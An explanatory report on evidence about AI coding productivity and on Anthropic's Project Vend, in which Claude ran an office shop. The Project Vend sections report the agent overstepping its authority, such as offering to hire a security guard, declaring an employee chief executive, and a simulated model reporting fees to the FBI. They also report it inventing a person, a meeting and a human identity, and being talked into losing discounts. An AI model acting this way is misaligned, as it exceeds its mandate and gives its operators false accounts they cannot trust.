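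The test is also limited as an assessment of agents. METR used a simple scaffold and chose tasks with many good tests, and both projects had high standards. An agent might do better on a small project that doesn't require thorough documentation. The result supports a narrow version of the completion claim, that in early 2025 this agent could not finish a change to the standard of a large open-source project.

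### Claims the researchers do not make

Becker and colleagues expected people to overgeneralize their result, and they listed six claims for which they say they provide no evidence:

- "AI systems do not currently speed up many or most software developers."
- AI does not speed up people outside software development.
- AI "in the near future will not speed up developers in our exact setting".
- Nobody could use the existing tools more effectively and achieve a speedup in the same setting.
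- Developers with much more experience of AI would not work faster with it.
- "These developers are not sped up on any tasks."

The researchers give reasons for caution about each of them. For example, they think AI may save a lot of time on small new projects or in code the developer does not know. They also note that Cursor normally generates only a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per request, and that a system that generated many solutions and picked the best might have been more useful.

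### How people read the result

METR considered giving the slowdown less prominence, for example by titling the main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because its researchers suspected that the slowdown would not apply to other ways of working or to later models. But METR decided that this would understate a real effect it had measured. It also worried that its staff, many of whom thought AI was advancing quickly, might be wrong, in which case playing down the slowdown would mislead people. This makes it less likely that METR emphasized the slowdown to make AI look bad.

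Early reports were often careful. Reuters (2025) wrote on 10 July 2025, the day the trial was published, that AI had slowed experienced developers working in code they knew. On the same day, Newman (2025) stressed in *Not So Fast* how much even experienced developers overestimated their gains. A developer's blog post from the next day, *AI makes them slower* (2025), called the difference between reported and measured productivity the real takeaway and said it matched the blogger's own experience.

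Some critics applied the result to job cuts. *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, a comment on a Bucknell University website, expressed hope that the paper would reach the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that hope to reduce their workforce with AI. The paper gives those executives good reason to distrust their employees' estimates of how much time AI saves. It is much weaker evidence about future job cuts, because it did not test whether AI could replace anyone and used models from early 2025.

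People who liked AI tools had mixed reactions. The blogger L. M. Orchard, after a month of intensive AI-assisted coding, wrote that the finding contradicted his experience, and pointed to the trial's small sample and specific setting. His experience is weak evidence against the trial, since its participants also felt faster than they were. Willison accepted Rush's warning against looking for a single cause, but admitted he was still tempted to attribute the slowdown to how well the developers already knew their projects.

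In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the software engineer Goedecke praised the trial for using up-to-date tools when many studies still relied on GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5. That advantage was temporary, and in its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, METR called the result a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI in a specific setting.

People still cite the trial more than a year later. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an article updated on 4 October 2026, describes it as the most credible test of AI coding tools up to that time. The article also acknowledges that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current effect. A trial of 16 developers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet cannot show what has happened to productivity since, so the claim in the article's title needs other evidence.

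## The attempt to repeat the trial, and later evidence on developers

In August 2025, a month after publishing its first trial, METR began a second one to see how the effect of AI tools was changing. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

### The second experiment

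Ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and METR recruited 47 new ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each task.

The tools had changed since the first trial. More developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task while the developer does something else. The new recruits also came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

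| Developers | Data from | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers (10) | August 2025 onward | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits (47) | August 2025 onward | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero. The small saving among the new recruits is a little surprising, because METR had suggested after the first trial that AI might help more in small, new projects. But the intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

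### Why METR distrusts the result

METR's main concern is a selection effect, which distorts results when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One developer from the original study was torn about returning, explaining, "also I really like using AI!" The experiment therefore tended to leave out developers who expected the most from the tools.

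In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of participating developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows why the coin flip cannot correct for this. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. On six of them AI saves only five minutes, but on the other four it saves an hour. With AI, the ten tasks would take an average of 73 minutes:

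(6 × 95 + 4 × 40) / 10 = 73

So AI saves this developer 27%. But the developer doesn't want to risk doing the last four tasks by hand and submits only the first six. METR can randomize only those six, so it finds a saving of 5%. Collecting more tasks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate near 5%.

Lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse, since developers were compensated less for giving up a tool. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it cannot separate the two effects.

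Some developers also abandoned tasks after the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people tend to give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, working without AI will look faster than it is. This damages the comparison differently from withholding tasks, because the two groups of finished tasks are no longer alike.

Agents also made it hard to record time. If a developer gives an agent a task, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends ten minutes checking the result, the task takes 50 minutes by the clock but little more than ten minutes of the developer's attention. Some participants told METR that they found time on such work hard to report. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they did, depended on whether they could use AI, so tasks that took the same time did not always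 produce comparable work.

METR considers these other problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates, because the missing cases are probably those where AI helps most. It also thinks AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, partly based on conversations with participants. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

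An outside analysis gives a rough idea of how the missing developers and tasks might have changed the result. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, combined all the developers in METR's published data and estimated that AI saved 6% of their time. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most in the data, which raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%.

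TFD offers this only as an illustration, with assumptions chosen to favor a large speedup. Even so, 20% is not an upper limit. Doing a task in two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, and if developers withheld many such tasks, the remaining data would show little sign of them.

### Two ways to misread the trials

METR itself considers the data from the second experiment too compromised to be reliable. *METR's developer productivity research*, a 2026 blog post, pointed this out in correcting some people's claim that the experiment proved an 18% gain. The claim also leaves out the 47 new recruits, who make up most of the sample and saved an estimated 4%.

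The opposite mistake is to treat the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, Fortune, 5 January 2026) called the first trial "recent", although its developers had done most of their tasks almost a year earlier with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR published its account of the second experiment seven weeks after the article, so Rogelberg could not have known about it. Anyone who cites the slowdown now should add that METR no longer believes it holds.

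### What developers say about their own gains

METR listed several other ways to study productivity, including surveys, data on developers' normal work and experiments in which everyone does the same task. Surveys are the cheapest of these, and METR published one in May 2026. Between February and April, it had asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders.

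The survey distinguished speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in an hour an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but if the dashboard matters little to the project, the researcher's work has not become much more valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used.

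Two of those questions should have produced about the same answer but did not, so respondents probably found the gain hard to estimate. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged theirs. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

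The respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR still considers the averages plausible, but thinks respondents might have given lower figures if they had thought longer about the questions.

The respondents' memories of 2025 are another reason for caution. The median respondent thought that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. Around that time, the developers in METR's first trial held a similar belief about their speed, but their recorded times contradicted it. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but the survey does not show whether they were.

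Less careful polls have produced larger estimates of the speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which examined the company's internal data that autumn, treated the polls as very weak evidence, noting that people had answered with little effort and that speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

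### Twice as many pull requests at one company

Company records don't rely on people's memory, and they cover people who would never agree to give up AI for a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within twelve months. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. During that period the developers used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code.

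The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, as well as AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 50% and those colleagues' output rose by 20%, this method would attribute a 25% increase to AI (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

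The paper's preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level at the rate developers were using it by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then rose further as they used it more. This could mean that people need time to learn the tools, as Willison suspected after METR's first trial. But more productive developers also accumulate more use, and the models improved over the same months, so the data do not show how much practice contributed.

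The estimated size of the effect also depends on the method. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with developers who had not yet started using AI, two standard techniques gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these techniques understate a gain that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

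Developers don't seem to have responded to the public target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI can write longer code than a task needs, so the larger pull requests do not prove that developers accomplished more. The researchers say they did not measure the value of the added code.

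The extra code also needed reviewers. Pull requests at the company roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company coped largely by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

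He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which the average project was about ten years old, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

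### From writing code to releasing software

Pull requests are still an intermediate step toward the finished software a company sells. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the effect of AI through the later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

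The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until a task is done. These are the estimated effects of adopting all of them:

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
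| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted increases of 180% in coding activity, measured in commits, and 30% in releases are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

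Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work such as reviewing and testing. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human work. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If code and review matter equally at a stage (θ = 0.5), doubling the code raises the stage's output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%, because the time available for review would stay the same.

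The researchers fitted σ to the same decline the model is meant to explain, so the estimate does not independently confirm that people are the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using records of code, tasks and meetings from 718 companies up to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and larger projects they finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks do not seem to have become bigger either.

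Chen and Stratton saw the delay in code review. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. He et al. also found a delay, even though their company had handed much of the reviewing to AI. After the company set its target, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 22% longer from start to finish than others of a similar size by the same developer.

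More software does not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that more new apps have come out since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where AI might be more valuable.

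### Why time and output can disagree

A developer can take longer on each task and still finish more of them. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. If the developer runs three agents at once, each task might take 80 minutes from start to finish, but all three would be done in that time. Each task would take a third longer, yet the developer would finish more than twice as many per hour. Whether METR's method would measure the slowdown or the increase in output depends on how the developer divides the 80 minutes between the tasks.

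The measures also cover different tasks. METR's developers chose their tasks before the coin flip, so the work was roughly the same in both conditions. A count of pull requests includes whatever developers choose to do once they have AI, and they may choose more of the work that AI makes easy. Some of that work will be useful, but some, like the dashboard that nobody needed, will not.

METR timed the developers who wrote the code but not the reviewers. If AI saves the developer an hour but adds 40 minutes to a colleague's review, the trial records a saving of an hour, while the company saves only 20 minutes. A count of pull requests also misses the extra review time, but a count of finished projects should eventually reflect it.

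So a company could at the same time have slower developers, more pull requests and about the same number of finished products. The best measure of usefulness would be finished work of known quality, which none of these studies has. The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to argue that AI coding tools are useless to developers, but it also gives companies little reason to expect twice as many products from twice as many pull requests.

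### A fixed task for everyone

On 30 November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a small trial that used another design on its list. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

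This design avoids the worst problems of the second experiment. Everyone gets the same task, so participants cannot hold back the ones that suit AI. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse to take part. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

The pilot suggests that a result from one model can become outdated when the next is released. But the task had an unusually clear goal, since anyone can measure how fast a program runs, and the gain might be smaller in work where success is harder to check. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. Because everyone had AI, the pilot also cannot show how long the work would have taken without it, the question METR's first two experiments were meant to answer.

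## Project Vend: Claude's first month running an office shop

In Project Vend, an agent had to run a small business for about a month and work out for itself what needed doing, whereas in METR's trials people directed the AI and checked its work. Anthropic published its account of the project on 27 June 2025.

The idea came from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, then helped Anthropic try the same thing with a real shop. Anthropic wrote that a failure would suggest that "vibe management", or leaving a business to an AI, would not soon follow "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write their software.

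### The shop and its instructions

The shop was a small refrigerator in the lunchroom, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could store about 30 of each product and was not to order far more than that. Anthropic also told it that it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks.

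Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack. People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff came to the office to restock the shop and, according to Claudius's instructions, charged by the hour for this but answered questions for free.

Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The email tool could not send real emails, so Claudius's orders went to Andon Labs' staff. In *What Is Claude?*, a February 2026 New Yorker article, Lewis-Kraus calls this a precaution that turned out to be justified. The month therefore did not test whether Claudius could deal with real suppliers on its own. The staff did not prevent bad purchases, such as the metal cubes.

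### Where the money went

Anthropic published a graph of the shop's net worth. The figures below come from Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness and read values off the graph, and from TIME, which had early access to the research and reported the final value.

| Point in the month | Approximate net worth |
|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 |
| After a steady decline | $850 |
| After a slow recovery | $900 |
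| After a sudden drop | $750 |
| End | Just under $800 |

The shop lost a little over $200 that month, about a fifth of what it started with. Most of that loss came from a sudden drop caused by tungsten cubes. The drop was about 17% of the shop's net worth at the time, which matches Lewis-Kraus's report of a 17% loss on a single day in April. The shop was already down about $100 before the drop, so it would probably have lost money without the cubes.

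It's less clear whether buying the cubes or selling them caused the drop. Anthropic attributes it to the purchase of many cubes that Claudius later sold for less than it had paid, while Lewis-Kraus describes an accidental fire sale. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, unsold stock counts toward net worth at its wholesale price, so buying goods leaves net worth unchanged and only selling them below cost reduces it. If Anthropic used the same rule, the drop must have come from the sales.

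### Drinks, discounts and metal cubes

Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, which sold online for $15. The $85 profit, before labor costs, would have covered about two fifths of the month's loss.

The staff discount was a more lasting problem. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. At that rate, the shop would collect about 75% of its listed prices on average:

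0.99 × 75% + 0.01 × 100% = 75.25%

Suppose a drink cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3.00. The shop would make 60 cents at full price and lose 15 cents with the discount. Claudius could have kept the discount and raised all its prices by a third, but Anthropic reports only one price increase in response to demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 (18%) for Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin.

Customers talked Claudius into further concessions. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that it often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a customer's complaint that a colleague had received a discount code and they had not. It let people apply discounts to prices it had already quoted. Employees also made up their own codes, and according to Lewis-Kraus, one of them got 100% off.

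An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that even a small block is heavy, and others soon wanted one too. TIME reports that Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. It had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. If these cubes accounted for the whole $150 drop, the average loss was less than $4 each, so slightly higher prices would have avoided it. Anthropic thinks the cubes could have had a high profit margin.

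Other mistakes had less to do with haggling. Claudius charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside an employee fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it also told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. (Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius itself made payments to the invented account, but Anthropic's version is first-hand.)

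### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

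Lewis-Kraus adds that Claudius complained to Andon Labs' management about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone" and claimed to have phoned the main office. Axel Backlund replied that Claudius must have hallucinated the call, because the company had no main office.

The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In a message quoted by TIME, Claudius claimed to be standing at the vending machine and promised to stay until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

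It was April Fool's Day, which seems to have given Claudius a way to explain its claim to be a person. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, where it was told that it had been modified, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It admits that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, such as telling Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was really using Slack. But it does not claim that this caused the confusion. Anthropic published only an excerpt of the instructions and none of the notes from before the episode, so outsiders can't check whether an early false entry led to the later ones.

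Shane offers a more general explanation in AI Weirdness. She compares language models to improvising actors and says they follow instructions only while doing so is the most likely next line in the script. In her view, a model cannot tell whether it is in an ordinary sales conversation or a science fiction story, and she doesn't expect this problem to go away. Her account resembles Marcus's argument about mimicry. It fits Claudius's claim about the blazer well, but it doesn't explain why the episode began on that day or why Claudius mostly did not claim to be human during the rest of the month.

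Similar failures in the simulation are better documented. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived, decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found that most breakdowns began in a similar way, with a model treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. A person could have checked again later, but the models kept acting on the mistake. Claudius did much the same with Sarah, although nobody knows what caused its first mistake.

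Anthropic presents the episode as a sign of how unpredictable these models are when they work with long histories. The length of the history can't be the whole explanation, at least in the simulation. There, when a model's memory filled up was almost unrelated to when it stopped selling (correlation 0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

### What Claudius did well

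Claudius was good at finding products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It also took up a customer's suggestion to collect orders in advance and announced a "Custom Concierge" service for special requests. This was sensible because advance orders reduce the risk of unsold stock.

Anthropic says that Claudius also refused improper requests. Employees had tried to buy methamphetamine and medieval weapons, among other things, and to get instructions for making harmful substances.

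Claude could refuse an order for drugs but not a request for a discount. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too eager to please. That seems plausible, because a discount looks like a harmless favor. A shopkeeper has to refuse many otherwise harmless requests because they are bad for the business.

### Anthropic's verdict

Although Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", it thought most of the failures had clear remedies. Claudius could get firmer instructions and regularly review how the business was doing. Better search tools and a system for tracking customers would help with its research and memory. In the longer term, developers could train a model by rewarding good business decisions. Anthropic also expected newer models to do better even without these changes.

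These remedies match the mistakes fairly well. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented most of the loss on the cubes. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the blazer episode, so it is harder to say what would have prevented it. By the time of the post, Andon Labs had already given Claudius better tools. Anthropic said these had made it more reliable but gave no figures.

Anthropic also bases its prediction about AI middle managers on the argument that an AI does not need to be perfect to be adopted and only has to compete with people at a lower cost. The first month's results can't test this argument because Anthropic did not report what it cost to run the model, how many hours Andon Labs' staff worked or how much a human shopkeeper would have earned. A shop this small might not earn enough to pay for any manager.

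Petersson has since claimed that the shop did very well within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, though as a founder of Andon Labs he is hardly neutral. (The next section covers the later results.)

### Comedy, warning or early sign

Many reports treated the shop as comedy. VentureBeat called the results hilariously bad and compared the blazer episode to a nervous breakdown. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* told readers that their local shop was safe "at least for the time being". It also said that Claudius had tried to fire its human workers, though Claudius had only threatened to look for another restocking service.

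Futurism drew the more serious conclusion that the experiment showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world, and it rejected Anthropic's description of the shop as close to success. It is indeed hard to call losing a fifth of the shop's value in one month close to success. But the shop was slowly gaining value before Claude bought the metal cubes, and a few better decisions could have brought it close to breaking even.

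Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025), used the shop to argue that agents were not ready for the real world. He called the failures profound because Claudius had set prices without first finding out its costs and had forgotten lessons it had just learned. He noted that the model, Claude 3.7, was already six months old and asked whether newer models did better.

To answer this, Newman turned to AI Village, a project in which several models work towards a goal more or less continuously. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks struggling to open an online merchandise store and blamed software bugs, most of which turned out to be its own misplaced clicks. GPT-5 spent a week playing Minesweeper without coming close to winning. Newman concluded that robust agents were still years away. His examples show that newer models could fail badly at open-ended work. But many of these failures came from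 having to operate a computer through its screen, whereas Claudius had simple tools for its main tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a newer model would have sold the cubes at a loss.

Willison's first thought on reading about the set-up was the agent's gullibility, and he asked who wouldn't be tempted to trick a vending machine into giving away tungsten cubes. Shane thought a company shop was a good place to test such an agent because it could do little damage there.

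Other reports took the prospect of AI managers more seriously. TIME discussed the experiment alongside a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might eliminate nearly half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The magazine concluded that AI would not take people's jobs just yet, but noted that Anthropic's researchers still expected it to take over large parts of the economy. The Decoder called the shop an economic flop but also reported Anthropic's optimism.

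The story kept circulating after the model that ran the shop had been superseded. When Lewis-Kraus's article came out in 2026, Futurism's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* presented details from it, such as a bag of moldering potatoes, as further proof of failure. Lewis-Kraus had seen the potatoes on his first visit to the office, in May 2025, so they add detail to the original story but are not evidence about the agents of 2026.

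### How much one month can prove

Project Vend reports a single run, and runs of the same agent can differ widely. In the simulation, Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times with $500 to start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, well above the $844 that a person made in a single attempt. But only three of its five runs increased its net worth, and the worst ended with $476 and no sales. Claude Sonnet 3.7's month in the office may likewise have been better or worse than its typical performance.

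The simulated customers also could not ask for discounts or start a craze for metal cubes, both of which cost the real shop money. A formula determined how many products they bought, based on prices, the weather and the day of the week. This may be part of the reason an older Claude model usually made money in the simulation while a newer one lost money in the office, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

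Anthropic's employees were unusual customers because they knew how language models work and, Anthropic says, immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave. Six months later, Anthropic described them as mischievous and blamed them for goading the agent into selling at a loss. Ordinary office workers would probably have asked for fewer tungsten cubes and discount codes. But any shop that gives discounts on request will attract people who ask for them, so the weakness would matter elsewhere too. The employees may also have been more forgiving than the public, who might not return to a shop that told them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

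The experiment also had no human comparison. Anthropic says that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, which is easy to believe about the cubes and the blazer. It is less certain that a person could have made a profit, because the shop sold drinks a few steps from a fridge where they were free, and the whole business was worth only $1,000.

Anthropic's account explains many of Claudius's mistakes in detail but says less about the business as a whole. It does not report how many sales Claudius made, how many discounts it gave or how much each kind of mistake cost. The cubes account for the sudden drop, but the first $100 of losses could have come from discounts, free items, labor or slow sales. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents operate vending machines, criticizes tests with the opposite gap, which look mainly at the final outcome and so reveal little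 about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Even so, the month shows that this model, with these tools, could not be trusted to set prices for customers who argued with it. One well-documented case is enough to show this, because an owner who had left Claudius alone would have lost the money even if it might have done well in another month.

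## Project Vend with newer models, and in a newsroom

After the first month of losses, Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop open and gave Claudius newer models, better tools and two AI colleagues. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that this second phase had gone much better. Claudius had become good at finding products, pricing them above cost and selling them to honest customers, but customers who tried to trick it still often succeeded.

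### From one fridge to three cities

In phase two, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model to run a shop and added no new defenses against manipulation. It did rewrite the instructions and add several tools:

- A customer database kept track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders.
- The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
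- A web browser let it check prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites.
- Payment links let it collect a customer's money before it ordered anything.

Claudius still could not pay for goods itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo.

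The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. Across all locations, weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as the phase went on. This partly supports Petersson's claim that the shop did very well within six months. But Anthropic joked that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular products.

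People still did a lot of the work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and Andon Labs staff still restocked them and helped with orders.

### Which changes helped

Anthropic thinks forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Its new instructions told it to research both before replying. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. This made that part of the shop more like a workflow than an agent. That is good for a shop owner, but the better results don't necessarily reflect better judgment by Claudius.

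The manager, Seymour, was much less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the full price of a sale. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour.

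One reason is that Seymour and Claudius used the same underlying model, so the manager had many of the same weaknesses as the agent it supervised. In one message, the manager also miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions.

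Clothius did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of its products made a decent profit, including some tungsten cubes. The cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them itself, an improvement unrelated to the agents' capability.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and the employees who were its customers grew tired of haggling. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, with similar customers. Perhaps Sonnet 3.7 would also have stopped selling at a loss if it could see what each item cost. Tools alone can make a big difference, as they did for Claude Opus 4.1 in TheAgentCompany.

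### Onions, a security guard and an election

Claudius and Seymour still made some strange decisions. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree to a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the fixed price. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions rose to $0.80 a pound, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they fell to $0.50.

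Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Seymour canceled the plan. Few shopkeepers would have known about this law. But neither agent objected to a vending machine business betting on the price of onions, which is a stranger mistake than not knowing the law.

When an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have had to approve the plan anyway.

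The third failure happened while employees were voting on a name for the agent later named Seymour. A man called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee said that their whole part of the organization had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the actual business. The people running the project had to step in and give Seymour the job.

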